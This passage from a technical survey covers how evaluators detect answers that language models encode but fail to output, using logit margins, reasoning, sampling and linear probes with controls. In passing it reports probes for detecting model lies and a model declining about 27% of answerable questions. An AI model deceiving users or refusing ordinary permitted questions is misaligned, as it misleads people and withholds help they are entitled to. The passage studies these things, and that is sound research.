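The examples helped mostly by moving the threshold rather than by teaching the model logic, which is why they gained about as much as fitting a threshold. The researchers compared the margins on the same questions with and without the examples. Adding the examples reduced the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 but raised the AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did reorder some questions, since the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79.

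Worked examples can also supply information that the model lacked. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, worked examples with written reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 11.3% to 78.7%, and the paper attributes the gain to a general rule that the examples conveyed. Comparing AUROC with and without the examples helps to separate this effect from bias correction. If AUROC barely changes, the examples mostly corrected a bias.

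The order of the examples also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. An evaluator should try several orders before concluding that examples do not help.

### Allow reasoning

With up to 2,048 tokens of written reasoning, the 0.6B model answered 90.2% of the logic questions correctly, well above the 81% available from its original margins and close to the probe's accuracy of 89.8%. Reasoning may have brought out the same information that the probe reads, or the model may have worked out the answer afresh. Villuri and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

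The evidence for recall is stronger for factual questions, since a model usually cannot derive a person's birthplace by logic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of encoded facts, but only 5 to 20% of the facts that models had failed to reproduce even in their original context. This difference suggests that much of the gain depends on stored information.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested one way this could happen. They extracted the related facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list provided most of the benefit of reasoning. Since the model had produced these facts itself, recalling some facts appears to make others easier to recall. However, reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more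 often.

A gain from reasoning therefore shows that the model can reach the answer with more computation, but not that the answer was present before the reasoning began.

### Sample repeatedly

A single reply can miss an answer that the model gives fairly often. The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled replies are correct, the estimate is:

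pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 2 correct replies out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

This measure works only when lucky guesses are unlikely. A model that names a month at random has a better than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries. On a YES-or-NO question, even a strongly biased model will eventually give both answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose types of question with many possible answers. They found that the advantage of reasoning often grew with the number of samples, up to 100, so taking more samples without reasoning did not make up for its absence. Even 1,000 samples can miss right answers that a probe ranks first, as the earlier *Inside-Out* study found.

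*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* applies a majority rule to eight replies per question, which measures what a model does reliably, whereas pass@k measures whether any of k replies is correct. Majority voting would not have helped the 0.6B model, because YES was its more likely answer to every question.

When a commercial service hides its probabilities, they can still be estimated from how often each answer appears in repeated samples. Suppose two questions have margins of 2.4 and 3.5 in favor of YES. A model restricted to YES and NO, and sampled from its unmodified probabilities, would answer NO about 8% of the time on the first and 3% on the second. Telling these rates apart takes well over 100 samples per question, so estimating margins this way is expensive.

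### Why information cannot grow from the final state to the answer

Computing the logits from the final hidden state cannot add information about the correct answer, and neither can choosing an answer from the logits. Let *Z* be the correct answer, *R* the final hidden state, *S* the logits and *A* the model's answer. The entropy *H*(*Z* | *R*) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for an ideal observer who sees *R*. It is 0 bits if *R* determines *Z* and 1 bit if two answers remain equally likely.

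Because *S* is a fixed function of *R*, anyone who has *R* can calculate *S*. Seeing both is therefore no better than seeing *R* alone, so *H*(*Z* | *R*) = *H*(*Z* | *R*, *S*). Extra information cannot increase an ideal observer's uncertainty on average, so *H*(*Z* | *R*, *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*). The same argument applies to the step from logits to answer. Sampling adds randomness to that step, but the random draw carries no information about *Z*. Together:

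*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *A*)

The inequality covers a single prediction. Written reasoning can exceed its limit because the model processes the whole prompt again for each new token. The inequality also applies only from the final layer onward, because at earlier layers one token's hidden state can still gain information from other tokens.

Many studies cite questions that the model got wrong and a probe got right. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a small example to show why such cases cannot prove that the logits lack the answer. In the example, the correct class is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state equals the correct class. The logit for class 0 is always 0, and the logit for class 1 is the correct class minus 2.

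| Correct class | Final state | Logit for class 0 | Logit for class 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0, right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, wrong |

The model is wrong on every case of class 1, and a probe on the final state is right on all of them. But the logits also determine the class. The second logit is −2 for one class and −1 for the other, so a cut-off of −1.5 would give perfect accuracy. The remaining uncertainty about the class is 0 bits given the state, 0 bits given the logits and 1 bit given the answer, so all the information is lost when the model picks the larger logit. The 0.6B model's bias towards YES is a less extreme version of this.

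A fairer test is to train one decoder on the final state and another on the logits, then compare them on new questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public copies from different stages of training. Each prompt paired six entities with six tasks, added distracting text and asked for one entity's task. The researchers compared the decoders on the questions the model got wrong, using log loss, which penalizes a decoder for giving the right answer a low probability.

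At the end of training, the decoder trained on the logits did better than the one trained on the state by only 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0.179 in its favour to 0.162 against. Early in training, its lead was 1.811. An ideal decoder of the state could never do worse than a decoder of the logits, so the early result reflects the difficulty of training a decoder on many numbers with only 20 examples per class.

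The final result is only weak evidence that the logits retained everything. The state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the logit decoder on 18.1%, and picking one of the six listed tasks at random would give 16.7%. Both decoders were close to chance, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between them. In a separate run, a probe at a layer chosen on other data identified the right task on 95.3% of the model's errors. Information may therefore be lost before the final state, and this comparison cannot detect that loss.

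In another task, six models tracked the value of a variable through a Python program. The probe recovered many values that the models got wrong, but it did not do better than the logits for any of the six models.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Expected remedy |
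|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to hidden states |
| Absent | Low | About as low | None of these repairs |

"Concealed" means only that the margin does not reflect what the probe detects. The categories can overlap. The 0.6B model was mainly miscalibrated on the logic questions, but its probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.096. For the two larger models, the difference was about 0.01.

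A small difference in overall accuracy can still matter for individual questions. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the model, so the probe must also have got about 30 questions wrong that the model answered correctly.

Part of the signal in the logic test came from the conclusions, since a negated sentence can look implausible even without the premises. A probe that saw only the conclusions reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model also had the premises. The researchers built a maze task to remove this clue. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a given final position is correct. Every false position is the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so a probe cannot tell from the position alone whether it is correct.

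The 0.6B model also answered YES to every maze question. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. The method therefore does not find hidden knowledge every time a model fails. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap of about 0.12 is larger than any in the logic table, so gaps on other tasks may not be as small as the ones there.

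"Absent" here means that a linear probe found little beyond the margin. The model might still solve the longer mazes if it could write down each position.

Arbitrary answer symbols produce a failure outside the three diagnoses. With B for valid and A for invalid, the 4B model's ranking was reversed, and flipping the margin's sign would raise its AUROC from 0.03 to 0.97. The logits contained the verdict but attached it to the wrong letters. An evaluator should therefore look for AUROC values far below 0.5 and test word labels as well as letters.

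When the margin is near 0.5, a different question may still get the answer from the model, so the margin does not prove that only hidden states can help. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, changing "yes or no" to "true or false", or to Chinese, left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model below 40% accuracy. The model scored 100% when it had to choose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one reversed. The correct arrow was always option A, but a simple preference for A is unlikely to explain the score, since the model did badly on another version where A was also always correct. The arrow question is easier, though, because the model only has to choose the direction of an effect that the question assumes exists.

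## Training a probe to look for the missing answer

When a better grader, the output probabilities and new prompts all fail to recover the right answer, an evaluator who has the model's weights can look for it in the hidden states, usually with a linear probe. Training one requires questions with known answers, one run of the model on each question and a standard statistics library. The hard part is making the few choices that determine what the probe's accuracy means.

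In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no mistakes when both numbers used the same notation. When the notations differed, the models were right 50 to 70% of the time, while probes on their hidden states were right 93.5 to 98.9% of the time.

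### Choose a label

A probe learns to predict a label, which can come from the truth or from the model's own success. If the question is which of two numbers is larger, a truth label could be 1 when the first number is larger and 0 otherwise, while a success label could be 1 when the model answered correctly. Only a probe trained on truth labels can supply the missing answer. Training on success labels gives a probe that predicts whether the model will err, and its predictions may reflect little more than how hard the question is, as Ashuach and colleagues found.

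The choice of what a probe is trained to predict can greatly change the result. One test put 3,369 questions to Llama 3.1 8B from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no knowable answer. A probe for whether the question was answerable reached 97.4% accuracy. A probe for whether the model had correctly declined to answer reached at most 74.1%, although it used the same set of hidden states. Both figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%.

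Open questions have too many possible answers to give each its own label, so researchers label question-answer pairs as right or wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probes mostly on questions whose answers the models seemed to know, reasoning that a probe can learn to tell right from wrong only where the hidden states contain that information. If a model's greedy answer was correct, they used it as the right example, then sampled more varied answers to the same question until they found a wrong one.

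Pairing the examples this way also removes differences in difficulty. However, the correct example is always the model's preferred answer, so a probe could learn to recognise probable answers instead of correct ones. The study guarded against this by comparing the probe with the answer probability.

### Choose the tokens

A linear probe takes a single list of numbers, so the evaluator has to choose which token's hidden state to use. Most studies use the last token of the prompt. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token is the only one that can reflect the whole question. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this position, which makes the comparison between the probe and the output fair.

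Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared several positions in models that answer yes-or-no questions about document images. The last token usually gave the highest accuracy. The average over the image tokens stayed close to 50% for most models and tasks, partly because the image came before the question, so those hidden states could not depend on the question. The average over the question's tokens often did better in the early layers but declined towards the final layers.

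Averaging over tokens can also dilute a signal that only a few of them carry. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes to recognise security flaws in Python functions, where a flaw may sit in a single line. For all five models, probes performed best on the training data when they took the maximum over tokens, or over short windows of tokens, rather than the average or the last token.

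An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives its score as a weighted sum over the tokens' hidden states *a*ₛ:

score = Σ softmax(*a*ₛ · *q*) × (*a*ₛ · *v*)

Training fits both *q*, which determines each token's weight, and *v*, which detects the property. This suits cases where the relevant token varies, but it doubles the number of values to fit.

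Researchers should train a probe on the same kind of hidden state they will use it on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took a direction estimated at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score. This worked less well than applying it to the last token alone. The paper attributes the worse result to the mismatch between the token used to estimate the direction and the tokens it was applied to, but did not test directions estimated from all the tokens.

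Probing earlier tokens can also make a gap between probe and output hard to interpret. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), models miscounted items in a text, although probes on the tokens that mentioned those items recovered the count almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect). The count may never have reached the last token, or the output layer may have failed to use it there. A second probe on the last token would help distinguish these explanations.

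### Fit the classifier

A logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, training finds the values of *w* and *b* that minimise

Σ log(1 + *e*^−*y*(*w* · *h* + *b*)) + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the training examples and is large when the probe gives the true labels low probabilities. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

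The penalty matters because hidden states contain so many numbers. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to AI assistants. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, each probe had 4,097 values to fit. With more values than examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. A probe's accuracy therefore has to be measured on new examples.

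Researchers usually rescale each number in the hidden state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and should calculate the original mean and standard deviation from the training set alone. Software libraries often set the penalty through *C*, which equals 1/(2λ) in the formula above, so a smaller *C* means a stronger penalty. Choo and colleagues fixed *C* at 1. Wiryadi tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the strongest penalty, 0.01, worked best for every model.

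A simpler alternative, with almost nothing to tune, is to use the difference between the two classes' average hidden states as the direction. A small neural network can also pick up nonlinear information. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares all three on the same layer to see whether a linear probe is enough. Its network has one hidden layer of 128 units.

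A larger probe may compute the answer itself rather than read it from the model. Suppose a hidden state records separately whether each of two switches is on. A linear probe can't compute whether exactly one of them is on, but a small network can, even if the model never made that comparison.

A linear probe can also compute part of the answer itself. The first number is larger whenever log *a* − log *b* is above zero, and subtraction is a linear operation. If the last token's hidden state contained log *a* and log *b* separately, a linear probe could compare them even if the model had not. Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate each number's size and then compared the estimates. For four of the seven models, the probe trained directly on the comparison was much more accurate than this method, especially when the numbers were close, which suggests that those models had made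 the comparison. For the other three, the probe may have done the subtraction.

### Choose the layer on the training data

Evaluators usually train a probe at every layer, because the best layer varies by model and task. Choo and colleagues classified requests by whether they need outside information, whether they require a calculation and whether they change anything in the world. The best probes for these properties were at layers 14, 7 and 16 of Llama's 32, respectively. Kawasaki and colleagues also found that the best layer was often not the final one.

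Choosing the layer whose probe scores best on the test questions inflates the reported accuracy. If probes at 32 layers all guessed at random on 80 yes-or-no questions, their accuracies would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The best of 32 independent guesses would then average about 62%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller. With 10,000 questions, the best would average about 51%.

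An evaluator should choose the probe's layer, penalty and any cut-off using only the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the examples into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this so that each part serves once as the test set. To choose the settings, the evaluator splits the four training parts again. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), which predicts which news sources a question refers to, chose its layer and cut-off on the same scores that it reported, and acknowledges that this makes its results slightly optimistic.

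How much this matters depends on the study. Kawasaki and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever layer scored highest on the test questions, but with at least 6,000 questions per task, choosing the layer this way could add only a point or two to gaps of 7 to 26 points. *Causal Tongue-Tie* had only 80 test items, and its main text and appendix describe different ways of choosing the layer. Two layers fixed in advance still gave at least 0.919 accuracy, so the choice of layer explains little of its main result.

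The choice of layer matters far more for that paper's claim that the probe transfers to a second causal benchmark, CounterBench. The probe's accuracy on the two parts of the benchmark was 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24, but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. Layer 24 was chosen after these results were known, so the higher figures need confirming on new data.

### Hold out whole templates and topics

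A random split can put near-copies of the same question in both the training and test sets, so related examples have to stay in the same set. *Causal Tongue-Tie* kept each question and its reversed version in the same fold. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) split its data by question because hidden states from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other.

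A stricter test keeps a whole wording, topic or source out of the probe's training data. *Causal Tongue-Tie* tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 80 items, each worded in five ways. Probes trained and tested on the same wording had an accuracy of at least 0.95 for each of the five. When a probe was trained on one wording and tested on the others, accuracy averaged 0.672 and was sometimes no better than guessing. The model's own answers averaged 0.609 across the five wordings, so the probe's lead fell from about 37 points to 6 on unfamiliar wordings. Training on four wordings and testing on the fifth might give a better result, but the direction a probe learns clearly depends on the phrasing.

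Yuchi and colleagues similarly found that a probe trained to read the size of decimal numbers reached an *R*² of only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation. A probe trained on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals, while probes trained on both notations had an *R*² above 0.998. The comparison probes used one question template, so their 93.5 to 98.9% accuracy applies only to new numbers in that wording.

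Other researchers used harder tests. Choo and colleagues kept five subject areas for testing, such as healthcare appointments and government services, and added requests based on benchmarks they had not used for training. Wiryadi kept each software project entirely in the training set or the test set, then tested the probes on types of flaw absent from training. AUROC was 0.77 to 0.85 on types the probes had been trained on. On new types, the probes gave the flawed function a higher score than its repaired version in 61 to 67% of cases.

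### Score the questions the model got wrong

Overall accuracy does not show whether a probe recovers what the model misses, so the evaluator should report how often each was right when the other was wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, Choo and colleagues' results work out as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| **Probe wrong** | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The probe was right on about 93% of the requests that the model misclassified (29.6 out of 32.0) and about 95% of those that the model classified correctly, so the model's errors were only slightly harder for the probe.

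A probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong can mislead on its own. In the number comparisons, Llama 2 and Mistral almost always picked the second number, so nearly all their errors were on questions where the first was larger. A useless probe that always picked the first number would get nearly all of those questions right. Reporting accuracy separately for questions where the first number is correct and questions where the second is correct exposes this problem.

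The probe's answer may also be a guess. A quick check is to train two more probes on separate halves of the training data and see whether they agree. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B read records of login attempts, and a probe was used to identify the state of the account. It often confused "two failed attempts" with "locked", the state after a third failure. On these mistakes it was 79 to 93% confident, but the two extra probes agreed on only 34% of them. This suggests that the hidden states did not clearly encode the number of failed attempts.

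The probe also needs to be compared with the best available measure of the model's output on the same questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the length-normalised answer probability. It also trains each probe on five different training sets, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of examples. A classifier trained on the logits is a stronger comparison than the answer probability. In *What do your logits know?*, some probes receive only a few of the highest logits, and one version sets all the others to the lowest visible value. The method could therefore work with a service that returns only its top probabilities.

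### The gaps reported in 2026

Five studies from 2026 found large gaps between a probe and the model's own answers. The table adds Wiryadi's study of code for comparison, because it also measured how well the output probabilities rank the cases.

| Task | Models | Probe | Model's answers | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers across notations | 7 models, 7–8B | 93.5–98.9% | 50.0–70.0% | Not tried |
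| Causal questions that defy common sense | 8 models, 0.5–72B | 96.9–100% | 35.0–52.5% | Usual cut-off only |
| Questions about document images | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 70.5–92.9% | 54.4–68.0% | Not tried |
| What a request requires | 4 models, 7–9B | 92.5–94.8% | 54.4–69.5% | Not tried |
| Recognising unanswerable questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4% | Declined 24.4% of them | Not tried |
| Ranking flawed code above its repair | 5 models, 7–33B | 61–67% | 45–58%, best prompt | Used for ranking |

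None of the first five studies reports how well the logit margins rank the questions. Their gaps could therefore come largely from the final step of turning probabilities into an answer, as with the small model that answered YES to every logic question.

The number comparisons show signs of this. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 switched from always choosing the second number to always choosing the first. Five examples with the correct answer in alternating positions corrected the bias in three models and made all of them more accurate. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models still did little better than guessing.

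*Causal Tongue-Tie* read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" but compared only which was higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model tested as a replication answered "yes" to every item, but the margin between the two probabilities might still separate the two kinds of item. The researchers released the probabilities for each question, so anyone could calculate the AUROC of this margin without running the models again.

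In the study of document images, the models had to answer 1 for yes and 0 for no, and arbitrary symbols like these can make a model answer incorrectly when it would have answered correctly in words. Kawasaki and colleagues also used only questions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered incorrectly, which removed 78% of the original set. A larger Qwen model may have the same weaknesses as the smaller one, which would lower its response accuracy. Shared weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma and LLaVA models also had gaps.

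The 24.4% figure for unanswerable questions is not directly comparable with the probe's 97.4%. The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions, so treating its refusals as a test for unanswerable questions gives a balanced accuracy of about 48.5%, about 49 points below the probe. The refusals therefore carry almost no information about which questions are answerable. But the model was asked only to answer the questions, not to judge whether they had answers. Some of the unanswerable questions were subjective or hypothetical, and answering those is not always a mistake.

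The probes in Choo and colleagues' study also learned from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models were given only four and a description of the categories. Some of the category rules are arbitrary. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly intends to book one. Classifiers given only the text of the requests reached 83 to 86%, so much of the gap does not depend on hidden states.

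Fine-tuning the model on the examples used to train the probe makes the comparison fairer. In the number comparisons, it raised the average accuracy of the models' answers from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the original probes, so the average gap fell from 39 points to 5. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 32B reduced its gap from 25 points to 4 on questions about colours and shapes, but only from 25 to 16 on recognising words. These results show that a large part of some gaps disappears once the output gets the same training as the probe. They do not prove that the answers were already available, since fine-tuning can also teach a model something new.

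Wiryadi's results show how much the method of reading the output can matter. On familiar types of flaw, the probes were 21 to 28 points more accurate than the models' yes-or-no answers. On new types, the models wrote the same verdict for the flawed and repaired versions of a function in 72 to 97% of cases, but the probabilities behind those verdicts usually differed. When Wiryadi ranked the functions by these probabilities and used the best prompt for each model, the probes led by 3 to 16 points. Their lead over step-by-step prompting was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

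Even that lead may be too large for DeepSeek-Coder 33B with no examples in the prompt. The model ranked only 33.6% of the pairs correctly, well below chance, so reversing its ranking could give up to 66.4%, more than the probe's 60.8%. The reversed figure would be lower if many pairs were ties, which Wiryadi counted as errors, and separate data would be needed to decide whether to reverse the ranking.

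Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, since outsiders cannot read the hidden states of commercial models. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from 2025, got 94.2% of the mixed-notation comparisons right, so it does not show most of the failure that the probes were meant to explain. *Causal Tongue-Tie* provides the main evidence that the gap between probes and answers persists in larger models. Its probes beat the models' answers by about 50 points at both 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, although the output comparison used the same fixed cut-off throughout.

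## Ruling out gaps that the measurement itself creates

A probe that outperforms the model may have learned the task from its own training examples, or it may rely on a clue in the wording or in how researchers assembled the data. Researchers can also create or exaggerate a gap by using mislabeled data, using different metrics for the probe and the model, or choosing the probe's layer based on its performance on the test questions. Most of the controls for these problems take less work than training the probe.

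### A probe that learns the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a probe finds information in hidden states or merely learns the task from its labels. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. Their control task keeps the same sentences and the same 45 possible labels, but gives every word in the vocabulary one label drawn at random. If "cat" draws "adverb", every "cat" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels during its training, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

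Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 points at memorising random labels, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network or adding a well-chosen penalty on large weights made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

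Selectivity can also change which hidden states look better. A companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, describes a neural-network probe that reached 97.1% accuracy on a random, untrained representation of the words and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Probes on the second layer were 10.8 points more selective, which means they relied less on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would miss this difference and suggest that ELMo's training had added nothing.

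*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control because a lookup table solves the random task as well as any method can, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. The control score therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the hidden states, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

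The method has a larger problem when researchers apply it to questions and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs. In most studies of hidden knowledge, each question appears only once. Memorising a random label for one question does not help with another, so even a probe with unlimited memory scores at chance on new questions, and selectivity is just the real score minus chance. A control closer to the original would assign a random label to each recurring element, such as a topic, a person or a template, and include those elements in both the training and test sets.

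Evaluators can still use shuffled labels to check for a leak between the training and test sets or inflation from picking the best layer. If they rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, any score clearly above chance reveals at least one of these problems.

### Clues in the visible text

A surface baseline is a classifier trained on the same examples as the probe but given only the text, or simple features of it. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion of a logical argument instead of judging one already supplied. Probes on the hidden states seemed to predict which written conclusions were correct. But a surface baseline with ten visible features, including the answer's length, format and completeness, did at least as well on unfamiliar data.

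| Labels | Ten visible features, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The models mostly failed by writing fragments and unfinished conclusions, so an answer's surface features often revealed the error. Combining these features with the hidden states did not improve prediction. Before the model wrote anything, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also predicted success better than every probe.

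These results show that a probe's success on freely written answers is poor evidence of hidden knowledge unless the probe beats such a baseline. The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness. The model computes them from the same text, so a better probe might have matched the baseline.

Some probes pass this test. Choo and colleagues assembled 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79.1% accurate at classifying the property that the wording disguised, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a sentence's meaning). The probes must have used information that these classifiers did not capture.

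It is less clear how strong a text baseline should be. Whether a request needs a calculation depends entirely on its text, so a capable enough text classifier would match any probe by solving the task itself. A useful baseline can exploit shortcuts but can't solve the task. Researchers can sometimes remove the shortcut from the data instead. When Villuri and colleagues created false conclusions by swapping two roles in the sentence, a probe given only the conclusion reached an AUROC of only 0.592, compared with 0.915 when the premises were included.

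A probe also needs to outperform simple measures of the model's output, not just text baselines. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict where a model's answers to physics questions are sensitive to shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.16 higher than that of one based on the model's written reasoning. But a fitted measure of entropy, which reflects how widely the model spreads its output probabilities, reached an AUROC of 0.727, and the probe's was only 0.033 higher (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Comparing the probe only with the text baselines would have made the advantage of using hidden states look clear.

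### What the trained model adds to its input

Another control measures what training adds by running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) used it for probes that identify the genre of a text from Mistral-7B's hidden states. Training can also make superficial clues, such as words typical of one genre, easier for a probe to read. The paper's claim that if the probes do better on the trained model, they rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations therefore goes too far. A separate baseline on the input is needed to test whether the task requires a language model at all.

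In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) used both controls on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models read technical drawings as lists of lines, circles and other elements with their coordinates. One probe identified the relation between two elements from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. Another classified the whole drawing as having too few constraints, the right number or too many. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the categories that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

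| Method | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Probes on models with random weights | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Probes on trained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Models' own answers | 0.028–0.344 | Not tested |

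The probes' scores of 0.72 to 0.74 for whole drawings are weak evidence that the models had learned about constraints, because probes on the controls, models with random weights, scored 0.68 to 0.69. Training therefore added only 0.04 to 0.05. It added far more for relations between elements, 0.17 to 0.22, but boosted trees extracted about as much from the raw numbers as the probes did from the trained models. Part of the signal also came from the order in which the drawings listed their elements, since shuffling that order lowered the probes' scores by 0.11 to 0.13.

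The study also used shuffled labels, and its results illustrate the weakness of that control. The relation probes scored 0.678 to 0.720, with selectivity of 0.558 to 0.597, so the shuffled-label scores were about 0.12, which is chance.

The models' own answers were much worse than the probes, partly because of bias towards certain labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Liang and colleagues corrected for such preferences using prompts that contained no drawing. This raised the scores to 0.142–0.380, still at least 0.345 below the probes. The same kind of correction had recovered little on the logic questions, so some bias may remain. A separate offset for each label, fitted on labelled drawings, would be a stronger test. Adding four worked examples raised one Qwen model's score only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.138, but four examples can't show all eight relations.

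The researchers lightly fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs, 50 for each relation, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The scores for the models' answers rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Probes trained on the same 400 pairs reached 0.611–0.627, and boosted trees on the input reached at most 0.484. With equal training, the output did slightly better than the probes. The trained hidden states made the relations easier to learn from few examples. But, as in the number comparisons, the gain doesn't prove that the models had already worked out the relations.

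### Clues in how researchers assembled the data

If most positive cases come from one source and most negative ones from another, a probe can score well by recognising the source. This is a long-standing concern in medical imaging. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested image classifiers on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. A classifier that recognises the hospital could rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate instead of signs of disease, but this would fail elsewhere. Testing on a source absent from training exposes the problem. A simpler check is to calculate how well the source alone predicts the label.

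The misleading clue can also be whether the model is following its instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined probes for false statements, including statements by models told to play a character who gets facts wrong. Several published probes lost accuracy when telling the truth no longer went together with following instructions. The paper's new probe, trained on data that separated the two, was the only one whose AUROC never fell below 0.900 across three models and two test conditions.

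### Labels that contain the grader's mistakes

Random mistakes in the labels usually make a probe look worse. If a probe is right with probability *a* and a fraction *e* of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A probe that is right 95% of the time would score 86% if one in ten test labels were wrong. The same label errors also lower the measured accuracy of the model's answers, so they tend to shrink the measured gap between the two.

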